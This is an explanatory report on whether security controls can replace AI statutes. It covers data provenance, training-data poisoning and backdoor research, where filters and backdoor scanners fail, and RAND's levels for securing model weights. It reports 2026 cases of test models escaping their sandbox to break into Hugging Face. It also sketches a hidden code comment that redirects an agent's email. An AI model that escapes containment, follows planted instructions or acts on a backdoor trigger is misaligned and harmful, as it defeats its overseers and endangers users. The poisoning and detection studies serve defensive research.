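# Security controls as an alternative to AI regulation: securing data, models, connection points and compute

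## The proposal and the terms needed to judge it

A security control is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits theft, tampering, misuse or unauthorised access to a system. Examples include a locked server room and a rule that two people must approve a large payment. Banks and hospitals have relied on such measures for decades. Some policy groups, companies and officials, mostly in the United States, now argue that security controls are also the best way to make artificial intelligence safe, and that legislators should rely on them and on established practice instead of passing new statutes for AI.

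The debate mostly concerns large AI models, which are programs trained on large amounts of data to answer requests in plain language. Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, told a House subcommittee in June that people generally placed five US companies at the frontier, where models can handle the most complicated questions. He also described agents, which combine a model with software that lets it take actions, such as sending an email or running a program, as well as answer questions. Agents made the debate urgent. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models under test got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Reports of similar incidents at other companies followed.

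People on all sides use four terms loosely. Isolating the machine on which a company tests a new model is an example of a control. A control becomes best practice once practitioners widely accept it as sound, usually after a standards body or agency has written it down. A voluntary standard is a published set of requirements that no law compels anyone to follow, and it is often precise enough for an outsider to check whether a company meets it. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and a company that breaks one can end up in court.

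In the US, much of the voluntary guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, which can publish standards but cannot fine companies for ignoring them. A statute can make a voluntary standard mandatory. General laws against fraud, theft and computer intrusion already apply to AI companies, so a proposal to pass no new statutes would still leave those companies subject to existing law.

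### The case for relying on security practice

Supporters of the proposal argue that in much of what alarmed legislators in 2026, a model got out of a system or into one, and that engineers have long known how to prevent both. In *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) conclude from the post-incident reports on Hugging Face that longstanding practices, such as closer monitoring and a stronger sandbox (an isolated set of computers in which a model can act without reaching outside systems), could have prevented the breach or made it less serious. In *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, McKinney and Python (2026) make the same point about a wider set of breaches, including one that reached the Australian healthcare system's website. All five write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights nonprofit, as does Guariglia.

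Companies can also apply security controls without waiting for a legislature. The R Street Institute (2025), a Washington research organisation that promotes free markets and limited government, gave the White House an example. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone could download. Chat histories then leaked, and users found that they could get around the model's restrictions through prompting. Although no AI statute required it to, Microsoft put R1 on isolated servers with strict access controls so that researchers could experiment with it without exposing sensitive data.

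Another objection to regulation is that it is slow. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that at a House hearing on 2 December, Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked what good a regulation would do if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed beyond recognition by then. Guariglia's testimony gives this some support, since he said that a model at the frontier today will probably lose that place within a couple of months. Burlison's point is a good reason to keep technical detail out of statutes, but a weaker reason to have no statute, since Congress can set a duty and leave the detail to a body that revises its documents more often. The Stop Rogue AI Act takes roughly this route. It would direct NIST to write the standards for deploying agents securely, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after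 Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The last argument for the proposal is the burden of regulation. R Street Institute's *Key Cybersecurity and AI Policy Priorities for Trump's Second Administration* (2025) describes federal and state security requirements, some duplicative and some contradictory, that take up the time of teams who should be defending systems. An article from an R Street Institute working group adds that conflicting state laws make compliance harder for businesses and that overly intrusive federal rules could stifle smaller-scale innovation. The worry is reasonable, since a frontier developer can hire compliance lawyers and a start-up or university laboratory mostly can't. But R Street doesn't quantify the burden, and its complaint about conflicting state laws is an argument for one federal law. *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber* (Stewart Gloster and Bruce, 2025) also disputes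 that regulation holds back innovation, offering cybersecurity as proof that regulatory guardrails can speed it up.

McKinney and Python, the EFF writers whose evidence best supports the proposal, also report the most awkward fact for it, which is that some of the world's largest technology companies did not take known precautions they "could and should have taken". The companies also monitored their tests so poorly that they didn't notice most of the incidents until long afterwards. The breaches are therefore decent evidence that security practice works, but also that rich and expert companies will skip it when nothing compels them. Anyone who wants security practice to replace law has to explain what would make companies follow it.

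### Three positions and who holds them

People who praise security practice want quite different things from Congress, and three positions are worth keeping apart.

The substitute view holds that security practice should take the place of new AI statutes. It is hard to find anyone who holds this view without qualification, but R Street comes closest. For developers of open-source AI, it asks the government to provide a voluntary security checklist in line with industry practice, and it rejects licences, compulsory certification and "other heavy-handed regulation". It wants Congress to have NIST work with industry, academia and the public on voluntary best practices for transparency and oversight. It wants the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, to write security frameworks for individual industries such as energy and finance while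 "avoiding a top-down regulatory approach". It also wants NIST and CISA to set clear standards for how organisations collect, store and handle training data, and NIST to develop measures of model protection that auditors could use across industries.

Yet R Street does ask for legislation. The paper with the checklist also calls for a national privacy law that would override state laws and include data-security requirements, on the ground that existing federal requirements cover only certain sectors. It suggests liability protection for developers of lower-risk open models, which would normally take an act of Congress as well. R Street opposes laws aimed specifically at AI and wants the privacy law kept free of AI provisions. It therefore holds the substitute view for AI rules, especially for open-source developers, but not for security law in general.

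Other candidates fit less well. Bolt's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which suffered the attack, argues that existing cyber laws suffice. But six weeks earlier he was calling for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*. Burlison wants to know where existing laws fall short before Congress writes new ones, which puts the burden of proof on supporters of new laws but doesn't rule such laws out. At the same hearing, Nancy Mace, the subcommittee's Republican chair, suggested that private organisations may need to lead, according to White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*.

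At the hearing, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, called for enforcing existing laws. According to White, he named Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the commission uses to investigate companies' data-security practices, as the main tool. He added that if current law gave developers too little reason to avoid catastrophe, the commission could define a duty to mitigate grave risks from frontier AI. His proposal therefore goes well beyond trusting companies to follow a checklist. Existing law also has gaps. Johnson notes that the main federal hacking statute requires specific intent, and in many of the 2026 incidents no human had asked the agent to break in.

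The White House has acted, though not consistently, on something like the substitute view. In its 2026 National Policy Framework, quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC*, it told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and preferred existing agencies and industry-led standards. This rules out a new regulator but not new statutes. A June executive order then set up a voluntary framework for certain frontier models, and Tews (2026), in *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?*, asks whether it could become coercive in practice. At the end of September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a joint commitment with President Trump built on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, takes this to mean that the US will stick to self-regulation. However,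 signing a voluntary pledge does not show that a company opposes legislation, and OpenAI clearly does not oppose it.

Supporters of the narrow-statute view accept new legislation but want its content to come from security practice. EFF is the clearest example. Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues ask lawmakers to focus on the immediate risks that the incidents demonstrated and to close gaps in existing law, so that AI companies stop "taking unreasonable risks with the public's security". The November framework is based on the same diagnosis, that companies neglected basic precautions while testing frontier systems on machines with internet access. Guariglia had already asked in June for "carefully targeted laws" that address true risks without threatening technological development.

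Much of what Guariglia proposed depends more on government effort than on rules for AI companies. He wants agencies to disclose the software flaws they find so that publishers can fix them, and to stop hoarding them for espionage. Agencies should also shorten the "patch gap", the time between the release of a fix and its installation, keep accurate inventories, and retire software that nobody maintains. He also recommends programming languages that automatically catch a common class of memory error, which by the estimate he cites accounts for at least 65% of software vulnerabilities. In the same testimony, EFF asks for enforceable legal limits on government surveillance with AI, a harm that can occur even on a perfectly secure system.

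Some bills are close to this position. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that would give a federal AI centre a statutory basis and have it write "guidelines, best practices, and voluntary standards" for AI security. The draft goes further than EFF's request because it also contains an auditing regime, which one critic called aggressive.

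Supporters of wider regulation see security as a necessary part of a larger body of rules. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, the services that run models, the organisations that offer them to the public, and users to secure the systems they control. The other two strands of its proposal are transparency and testing before release, and measures to pace frontier development so that safety keeps up. At the December hearing, Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, called for mandatory testing, incident reporting and access for independent evaluators. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) calls for safeguards that cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as public releases.

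MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, trace the danger to the alignment problem, the unsolved technical difficulty of getting a model to do what its makers intend. Chilson traces the same incidents to people, who "designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives". Both accounts fit the facts OpenAI reports, since its staff reduced the safeguards for the test and the models then circumvented the remaining controls. A good enough sandbox contains even a badly aligned model, and to that extent Chilson and EFF have the stronger argument. It is much less certain that sandboxes will stay good enough as models get better at escaping them, and someone who doubts it has reason to want rules about which experiments companies run at all.

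### Security and safety

AI security means protecting AI systems against people, or other AI systems, that try to steal, subvert or abuse them. AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, whether or not anyone has attacked them. If an outsider tricks a company's chatbot into handing over a customer's messages, that is a security failure. The invented court cases that Guariglia mentions are a safety failure with no attacker. A lawyer asks a model for precedents, the model makes some up, and the lawyer files them, all without any security control failing.

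One event can be both a safety failure and a security breach. In the Hugging Face incident, nobody attacked OpenAI, so on OpenAI's side it began as a safety failure, while Hugging Face suffered an ordinary break-in.

In 2025 the UK and US both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. In February the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks such as the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the body that the draft bill in Roll Call's report would write into law. CAISI's new aims also leaned toward security, with voluntary standards and tests for national security dangers such as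 hacking and weapons.

Politics drove part of this. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. R Street quoted the speech approvingly the next month. It called AI "safety," in quotation marks, a frequent excuse for restrictive policy and presented security as the sound alternative. The choice of word affects the argument over statutes, because a list of controls might cover most of security but leaves out much of safety, including the lawyer's invented cases.

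### Five basic security measures

Most of the controls that experts recommend for AI build on a few older ideas.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. A company can encrypt files on a disk and messages sent across a network, making them useless to a thief who copies them without the key. But a computer must normally unscramble data to work on it, so an AI model is more exposed in use than in storage. The mathematical protection can also weaken, and White's report on the December hearing refers to recent developments in AI's ability to break encryption.

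Access control is the set of rules for who may do what on a computer system. The system first identifies the person or program making a request and then checks whether they have permission to read, change or run a file.

Multifactor authentication strengthens the first of those steps by requiring at least two different kinds of proof, typically a password and a code from a phone or a small physical key. A stolen password alone is then not enough to log in.

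Logging records who did what and when. A log does not stop an intrusion by itself, but it lets defenders notice one and reconstruct it afterwards, provided that a person or program examines the log and the intruder cannot erase it.

Least privilege means giving each person, program or AI agent only the access its task needs. An accountant doesn't need to alter the company's website, and an agent that sorts invoices doesn't need to make payments. Restricting access this way limits the damage when an account eventually falls into the wrong hands or an agent misbehaves.

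### One request through the four parts of an AI system

An AI system has four parts to protect: its data, its model, its connection points and its computing hardware. In an example from Guariglia's testimony that involves all four, a user asks an agent to find all the bugs in a program's source code and email the list to a certain address.

The request enters through a connection point, which is any interface through which users, programs or tools exchange data with a model. This could be a web page where the user types, or an API (application programming interface), which one program uses to reach another, if the user's own software sends the request. Encryption protects the request on the way, and the service checks the user's credentials before deciding whether to accept it. Someone with a stolen credential can run up bills or misuse the model under another person's name.

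The service passes the request to computing hardware, usually racks of specialised chips in a data centre that may belong to another company. The chips hold the model's weights in memory while processing the request. Whoever controls the machines might be able to read the weights or the user's source code, or tamper with the software running on them.

The model turns the request and the source code into a reply by running them through its weights, billions of numbers in the largest systems. A thief who copies the weights has the model, and can run it without the developer's monitoring and alter it to remove restrictions.

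The model's analysis of the code depends on two kinds of data, its training data and the source code it is given. It learned to recognise bugs from training data gathered months or years earlier, and someone who planted material in that data could have trained it to overlook a particular flaw. A comment hidden in the source code might tell the agent to send the list to a different address, and the model may follow the instruction because it receives instructions and material to analyse in the same stream of text.

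The agent then writes its list and calls an email program, which is a second, outbound connection point. Under least privilege, the agent could send mail only to the address the user gave, so the planted comment would achieve nothing. A log would record the attempt. The service may also store the exchange, and if the developer later trains a new model on stored conversations, the planted comment could end up in the training data.

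## Controls for data

Controls for data have to address where material came from as well as who might steal it, because planted text can end up in training data. Guidance close to the data standards that the R Street Institute wants from NIST and CISA already exists. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the NSA, CISA, FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK recommend ten practices, most of them familiar from ordinary IT security. (The NSA, or National Security Agency, handles electronic spying and code-making for the US government.) The guidance is not binding, and CISA's May 2025 announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, only encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

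### From collection to deletion

An attacker who wants to change a model's behavior has the best chance during data collection, when developers take in material from strangers. The first control is to vet the supplier. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) gives the example of a university website that offers test datasets. A careful user would ask whether the university made the datasets or only hosts them, and whether outsiders can upload freely. The second control is provenance, a record of where each item came from and what has happened to it since. The agencies want this record kept in a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite, so that nobody can alter the data without leaving a trace.

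Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses. When the owner of a listed site lets its domain name lapse, anyone can buy the name and put different content there. The agencies say that roughly $1,000 is often enough to buy the control needed to poison such a dataset, and sometimes $60 is. To guard against this, the compiler of the list attaches a hash to each item, which is a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if they change. Anyone who later downloads the item discards it if the codes don't match. Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because it publishes snapshots at known times. An attacker can edit pages shortly before a snapshot, leaving volunteers no time to revert the changes. According to an analysis that the agencies cite, attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Taking the snapshots in random order, or holding edits for review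 first, would make such attacks harder.

Once data is in storage, the main risks are theft and leakage. The first defence is encryption, both at rest (on disk) and in transit (across a network). Limiting access matters just as much, because otherwise an employee who does not need a dataset can copy it to a personal device. The agencies also recommend protecting against tampering by insiders. Anyone who changes a dataset should digitally sign the new version, which ties the change to that person, and the developer should check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the agencies advise stopping the training and auditing the whole database.

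Training exposes the decrypted data, though protected hardware can shield it. An attacker can also sometimes work out details of the training data by studying the finished model's answers. Developers can reduce this risk by replacing personal details with realistic substitutes, or by using differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise so that no single record has much effect on the result. Adding more noise increases privacy but makes the model less accurate.

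Test data needs protection because a vendor who obtained the questions could train a model to pass the test. Sherman imagines a government agency that tries out a vendor's model on a custom test set but encrypts the questions weakly, and a foreign intelligence service intercepts them.

New data keeps arriving while the system is in use. The agencies say that user feedback deserves the same security as training data if it feeds back into the model. Many systems also look up documents while answering, and an attacker who can add to that collection doesn't need to tamper with training. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats, describes an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per question.

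As a rule of thumb for monitoring, the agencies say that a slow decline in accuracy probably means real-world data has changed since training, while an abrupt change suggests an attack. This should catch clumsy sabotage, but it is poorly suited to detecting backdoors, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally until it receives the attacker's chosen trigger.

The last control is deletion. Before reusing or retiring a drive, its owner should wipe it with a method that makes the data unrecoverable. But wiping the drive does not remove what a model has already learned from the data, and removing that may mean retraining the model from scratch.

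### Sherman's map of existing standards

Sherman wrote his report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, partly out of frustration with how policymakers talk about "AI data". Around 2018 they focused mostly on who had the most training data, and by 2025 they had moved on to model weights. He thinks this leads to rules that protect one component and leave others exposed, and he lists seven components that need protection. Five are data or the model itself: training data, testing data, models, model architectures (how data flows through a model) and model weights. The other two, APIs and software development kits, are the code that carries data in and out. He leaves out agents for simplicity, which is a large omission after the events of 2026.

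Sherman then offers three ways to match these components to existing standards. An organisation can start from the state of the data, whether it is at rest, in motion or in processing. In NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, SC-28 covers information at rest and calls for encryption, offline storage and special hardware to hold the keys. SC-08 covers information in transit. For data in processing, he turns to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which links to controls such as account management and monitoring for leaks.

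An organisation can also choose controls by asking what a particular attacker wants, what it can do, where the organisation is weak and how bad the result would be. Sherman describes a university that fears an industrial espionage firm will take its health data. The firm is good at breaking into routers and phones, and the university has too many of these to secure, but the firm can't decrypt large datasets. The university is therefore better off encrypting the data, moving it offline and isolating the keys than trying to fix every router. Sherman points to NIST's guidance and ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, for help in choosing such measures.

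The remaining approach is to examine suppliers, which Sherman calls "Know Your Supplier" after the checks that banks run on customers. The organisation checks who owns a supplier and whether a foreign government could pressure it, writes security requirements into contracts, and asks for audits or an "AI bill of materials", a list of what went into a system. Sherman admits that this is hard because so many datasets are on free websites with no clear history.

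He concludes that existing practice covers many of the risks to AI data, including most kinds of theft, interception and leakage, and that these risks need no new controls. This supports the case for relying on established practice, but his worked cases are invented, so they can't show how well the controls perform. He also finds that existing practice does not cover at least two risks: poisoned training data, and backdoors that an attacker builds into a model through its training data or architecture.

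### Why encryption and access control do not stop poisoning

Encryption, access control and hashes all protect data after an organisation has collected it. If a web page contained poisoned data when the developer copied it, these controls will protect the poisoned data too, and the hash will show only that it hasn't changed since. An attacker can poison a dataset by publishing the data online and waiting for the developer to copy it, without breaking into the developer's systems.

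The agencies acknowledge that web-crawled data is the worst case because it has no trusted curator and no original version to hash. They suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. They advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. A hospital can follow that advice, but a developer of large language models mostly can't, because it depends on web-crawled data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the available documents in Dolma 3, a large open training dataset.

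Graf and colleagues estimated how much planted text would reach a training dataset. Of about 182,000 Common Crawl pages they examined, 3.4% had comment sections. To avoid vandalising real sites, they simulated the attack by replacing existing comments with planted ones and running the pages through the software that developers use to extract and filter text. The extraction step kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments then passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives an overall success rate of about 0.13%. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which the researchers consider feasible with automated commenting. Adverts wouldn't work because the crawler doesn't save their text.

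### How little poison it takes

The figure of 250 comes from an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The experiment tested the assumption in earlier research that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data. If that were true, large models would be safer, because even a small percentage of an enormous dataset is an impractical amount of text to poison.

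The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (another word for weights) from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset, each pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. They wanted the models to write normally until they saw the trigger and then produce nonsense. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

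Attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000. That was 0.00016% of the roughly 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.0035% of the 12 billion used for the 600-million-parameter model. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones an attack needed.

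This finding has limits. Producing gibberish on cue is more a nuisance than a catastrophe, and a 13-billion-parameter model is small by 2026 standards. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison varies with its size and with how far training has progressed, so "near-constant" is best treated as an approximation. Most importantly, Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive post-training, the later stages in which developers turn a raw model into a useful assistant.

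A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a more harmful backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the web text on which they trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger made the agent run an attacker's code. With 0.1% of the text poisoned and a trigger that looked like ordinary text, the largest model ran the attacker's code at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. With a trigger made of rare characters, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%.

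These attackers had about 240 times as much poisoned text as the 250 documents contained, since 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million. But the largest model still sometimes responded to the trigger when the poisoned share was 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the 250 documents. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the poisoning. After the first stage of training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

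Graf and colleagues found a seemingly opposite trend. They planted text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and later clean training reduced the resulting bias more in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The most likely explanation is that a bias shows up on ordinary questions, where later training can correct it, while a backdoor shows up only with a trigger that is absent from clean training. If so, as models grow, they may retain less propaganda but still become more vulnerable to hidden triggers. Nobody has shown how far either trend continues in frontier models.

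### When clean data makes poison stronger

The agencies recommend adding enough clean training data to outnumber a small amount of poisoned data, so that the model "forgets" the poison. The 250-document result already suggested that this protection is weak, and *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that it can backfire.

In the main experiment, the researchers told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model's output can carry faint traces of its habits, which another copy of the same model can pick up. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy on the lists, and it never answered in German. After they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned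 Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for the same number of steps on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone had no such effect.

Their explanation is that in the poisoned data the name and the task always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It finds it easier to link German to the task of writing number lists, and the link does nothing in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. The researchers express this in a simple statistical model, where L is the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out:

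L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how hard it is to make the model link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger than a. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to about 76%.

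The effect also appeared with more worrying behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained the model on examples of gaming a test, each with an instruction that openly asked for this. When the model was then given unrelated questions with that instruction, 6.7% of its answers were misaligned. The figure was 15.7% when clean examples made up 80% of the training mixture.

The agencies' advice is sometimes right. Unrelated clean data tended to weaken the backdoor, and when poison was already extremely rare, more dilution weakened it too. But the agencies also suggest adding clean data by creating slight variations of existing examples, and closely matching examples strengthened the poison most. Clarke and colleagues worked with small models and with fine-tuning, so the effect may not carry over to a frontier model's full training. The effect is still a serious problem for anyone who approves datasets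 one at a time, because a batch can pass every test alone and become dangerous when mixed with other data. Screening the content is not enough either. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a monitor and still make a small research model misaligned.

### What filters and scanners can detect

The NSA and its partners call filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and decline to prescribe a method. The filters that Graf and colleagues tested remove most pages with planted comments, but mainly because they remove most pages with comments of any kind. The filters passed 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with genuine ones. Rewriting the text with a model before training, as some developers do, removed planted gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted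 false claims survived.

Scanners that check prompts for triggers have a similar weakness. In *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), a test on models that handle both text and images, a gibberish detector flagged 70% of prompts whose trigger used look-alike characters. When the trigger was an ordinary word, every scanner missed almost all of the prompts.

Looking inside a model is a promising way to check the data it was trained on. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes how comparing a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning can reveal what the new data was about. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), one internal signal became active when only 5% of the training data was incorrect, although tests of the model's behaviour found no misalignment at that level. Developers can use such methods on their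 own models, but customers who only have API access can't.

Microsoft has built a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors that produce a fixed output, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. However, 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of about one in five, and the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its trigger and repeating it when left to write freely, which is unlikely for a trigger defined by meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about a fictional series, and only one of 512 samples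 was related to that trigger.

Other detectors have wrongly flagged clean models. In tests on small models, the method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged every backdoor, but it also flagged two of six clean models because they had learned at a different rate. A correction eliminated these false positives. In its first trial, the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) caught all three backdoored models but also labelled all five clean ones "suspicious". Such a scanner can help an auditor decide where to look, but its results can't justify certifying a model.

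Testing only a model's behaviour is weaker still. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that learned bad behaviour from training on insecure code and was then trained on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. It passed the standard tests almost perfectly but still misbehaved on some questions when the prompt resembled the insecure code training.

An outsider can therefore check whether a developer encrypts its data, limits access and keeps provenance records, but nobody can yet certify that a large model has no backdoor. The agencies seem to recognise this, since they suggest that buyers ask suppliers to certify that their data is free from *known* compromised material, which is about as much as a supplier could honestly certify. A law requiring models to be free of backdoors would face the same problem, but it could require developers to document their sources,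 disclose how they filter data and report any poisoning they find.

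## Controls for models

Poisoned data can corrupt a model during training. After training, the developer's main worry is theft. A frontier model's weights are files, and copying them leaves the originals in place, so the developer may not notice a theft for a long time.

### What a thief gains

The developer can't monitor a stolen copy of a model, because it screens requests, blocks dangerous answers and closes abusers' accounts only on its own systems. A thief can also remove the model's refusals with further training, because the model learned them through adjustments to its weights. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) rates the loss of these safeguards as much worse than the loss of the intellectual property.

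Running a stolen model is also cheap compared with making one. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the thief needs only two more things. One is computing power, which by RAND's estimate cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, against a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4. The other is the model's architecture, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. And nobody can recall a copy once it is out. RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had already leaked irreversibly by 2024. (For the same reason, there is no point in guarding copies of a model whose weights the developer has published.)

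RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to protect than a company's other secrets. Weights take up terabytes, and few people need to read the whole file. By contrast, an engineer can memorize an architecture, and much training data comes from public sources.

### RAND's attack routes and five levels

The RAND researchers interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and collected examples of past break-ins. They identified 38 ways to get at a model's weights, in nine categories. Some are routine, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee out of a password. Others include bribing staff, getting a spy hired, reading the faint electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off, and sending in soldiers. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods in the real world, and some are cheap, such as using a $180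 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

Strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed technician. Eight of the 38 attack routes are probably feasible for states but not for criminals or lone insiders, so a company that prepares only for criminals may overlook them.

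RAND sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a security level for each. Every level includes the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Main controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Access control, multifactor authentication, least privilege, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, managed encryption keys, logs of all sensitive activity, outside security reviews |
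| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Central storage, interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

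The first two levels are mostly ordinary best practice applied without gaps, and the experts largely agreed on them. But controls against insiders don't begin until SL3, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2. The experts disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 controls were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top state operation.

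RAND also said that SL5, the top of its scale, was "currently not possible". In its view, off-the-shelf products and standard industry principles could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. This matters for the argument that best practice can replace law, because there is no established practice at that level and part of it still has to be invented.

### Where companies stand

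Companies don't generally publish which RAND security level they meet, and RAND never meant its lists as a compliance regime, so any estimate of a company's level is a judgement. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few advanced ones might have started on SL4, and that some were much lower.

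That month Anthropic described more than 100 security controls for its weights, aimed mainly at "sophisticated non-state actors", roughly the group SL3 covers. In the accompanying report, Anthropic warned that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect". Other companies promised less. In the 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, pointed out that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause a mass-casualty event. OpenAI's framework, by Nevo's reading, committed it to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Protecting weights is a common element of the 12 company policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but the level of protection can vary widely between policies.

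Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt the security of even the better-defended companies. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes how, in April, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given to a contractor, on the day it opened the model to a limited set of organisations. Access to a model is less serious than theft of its weights, but suppliers with legitimate access are one of the routes on RAND's list.

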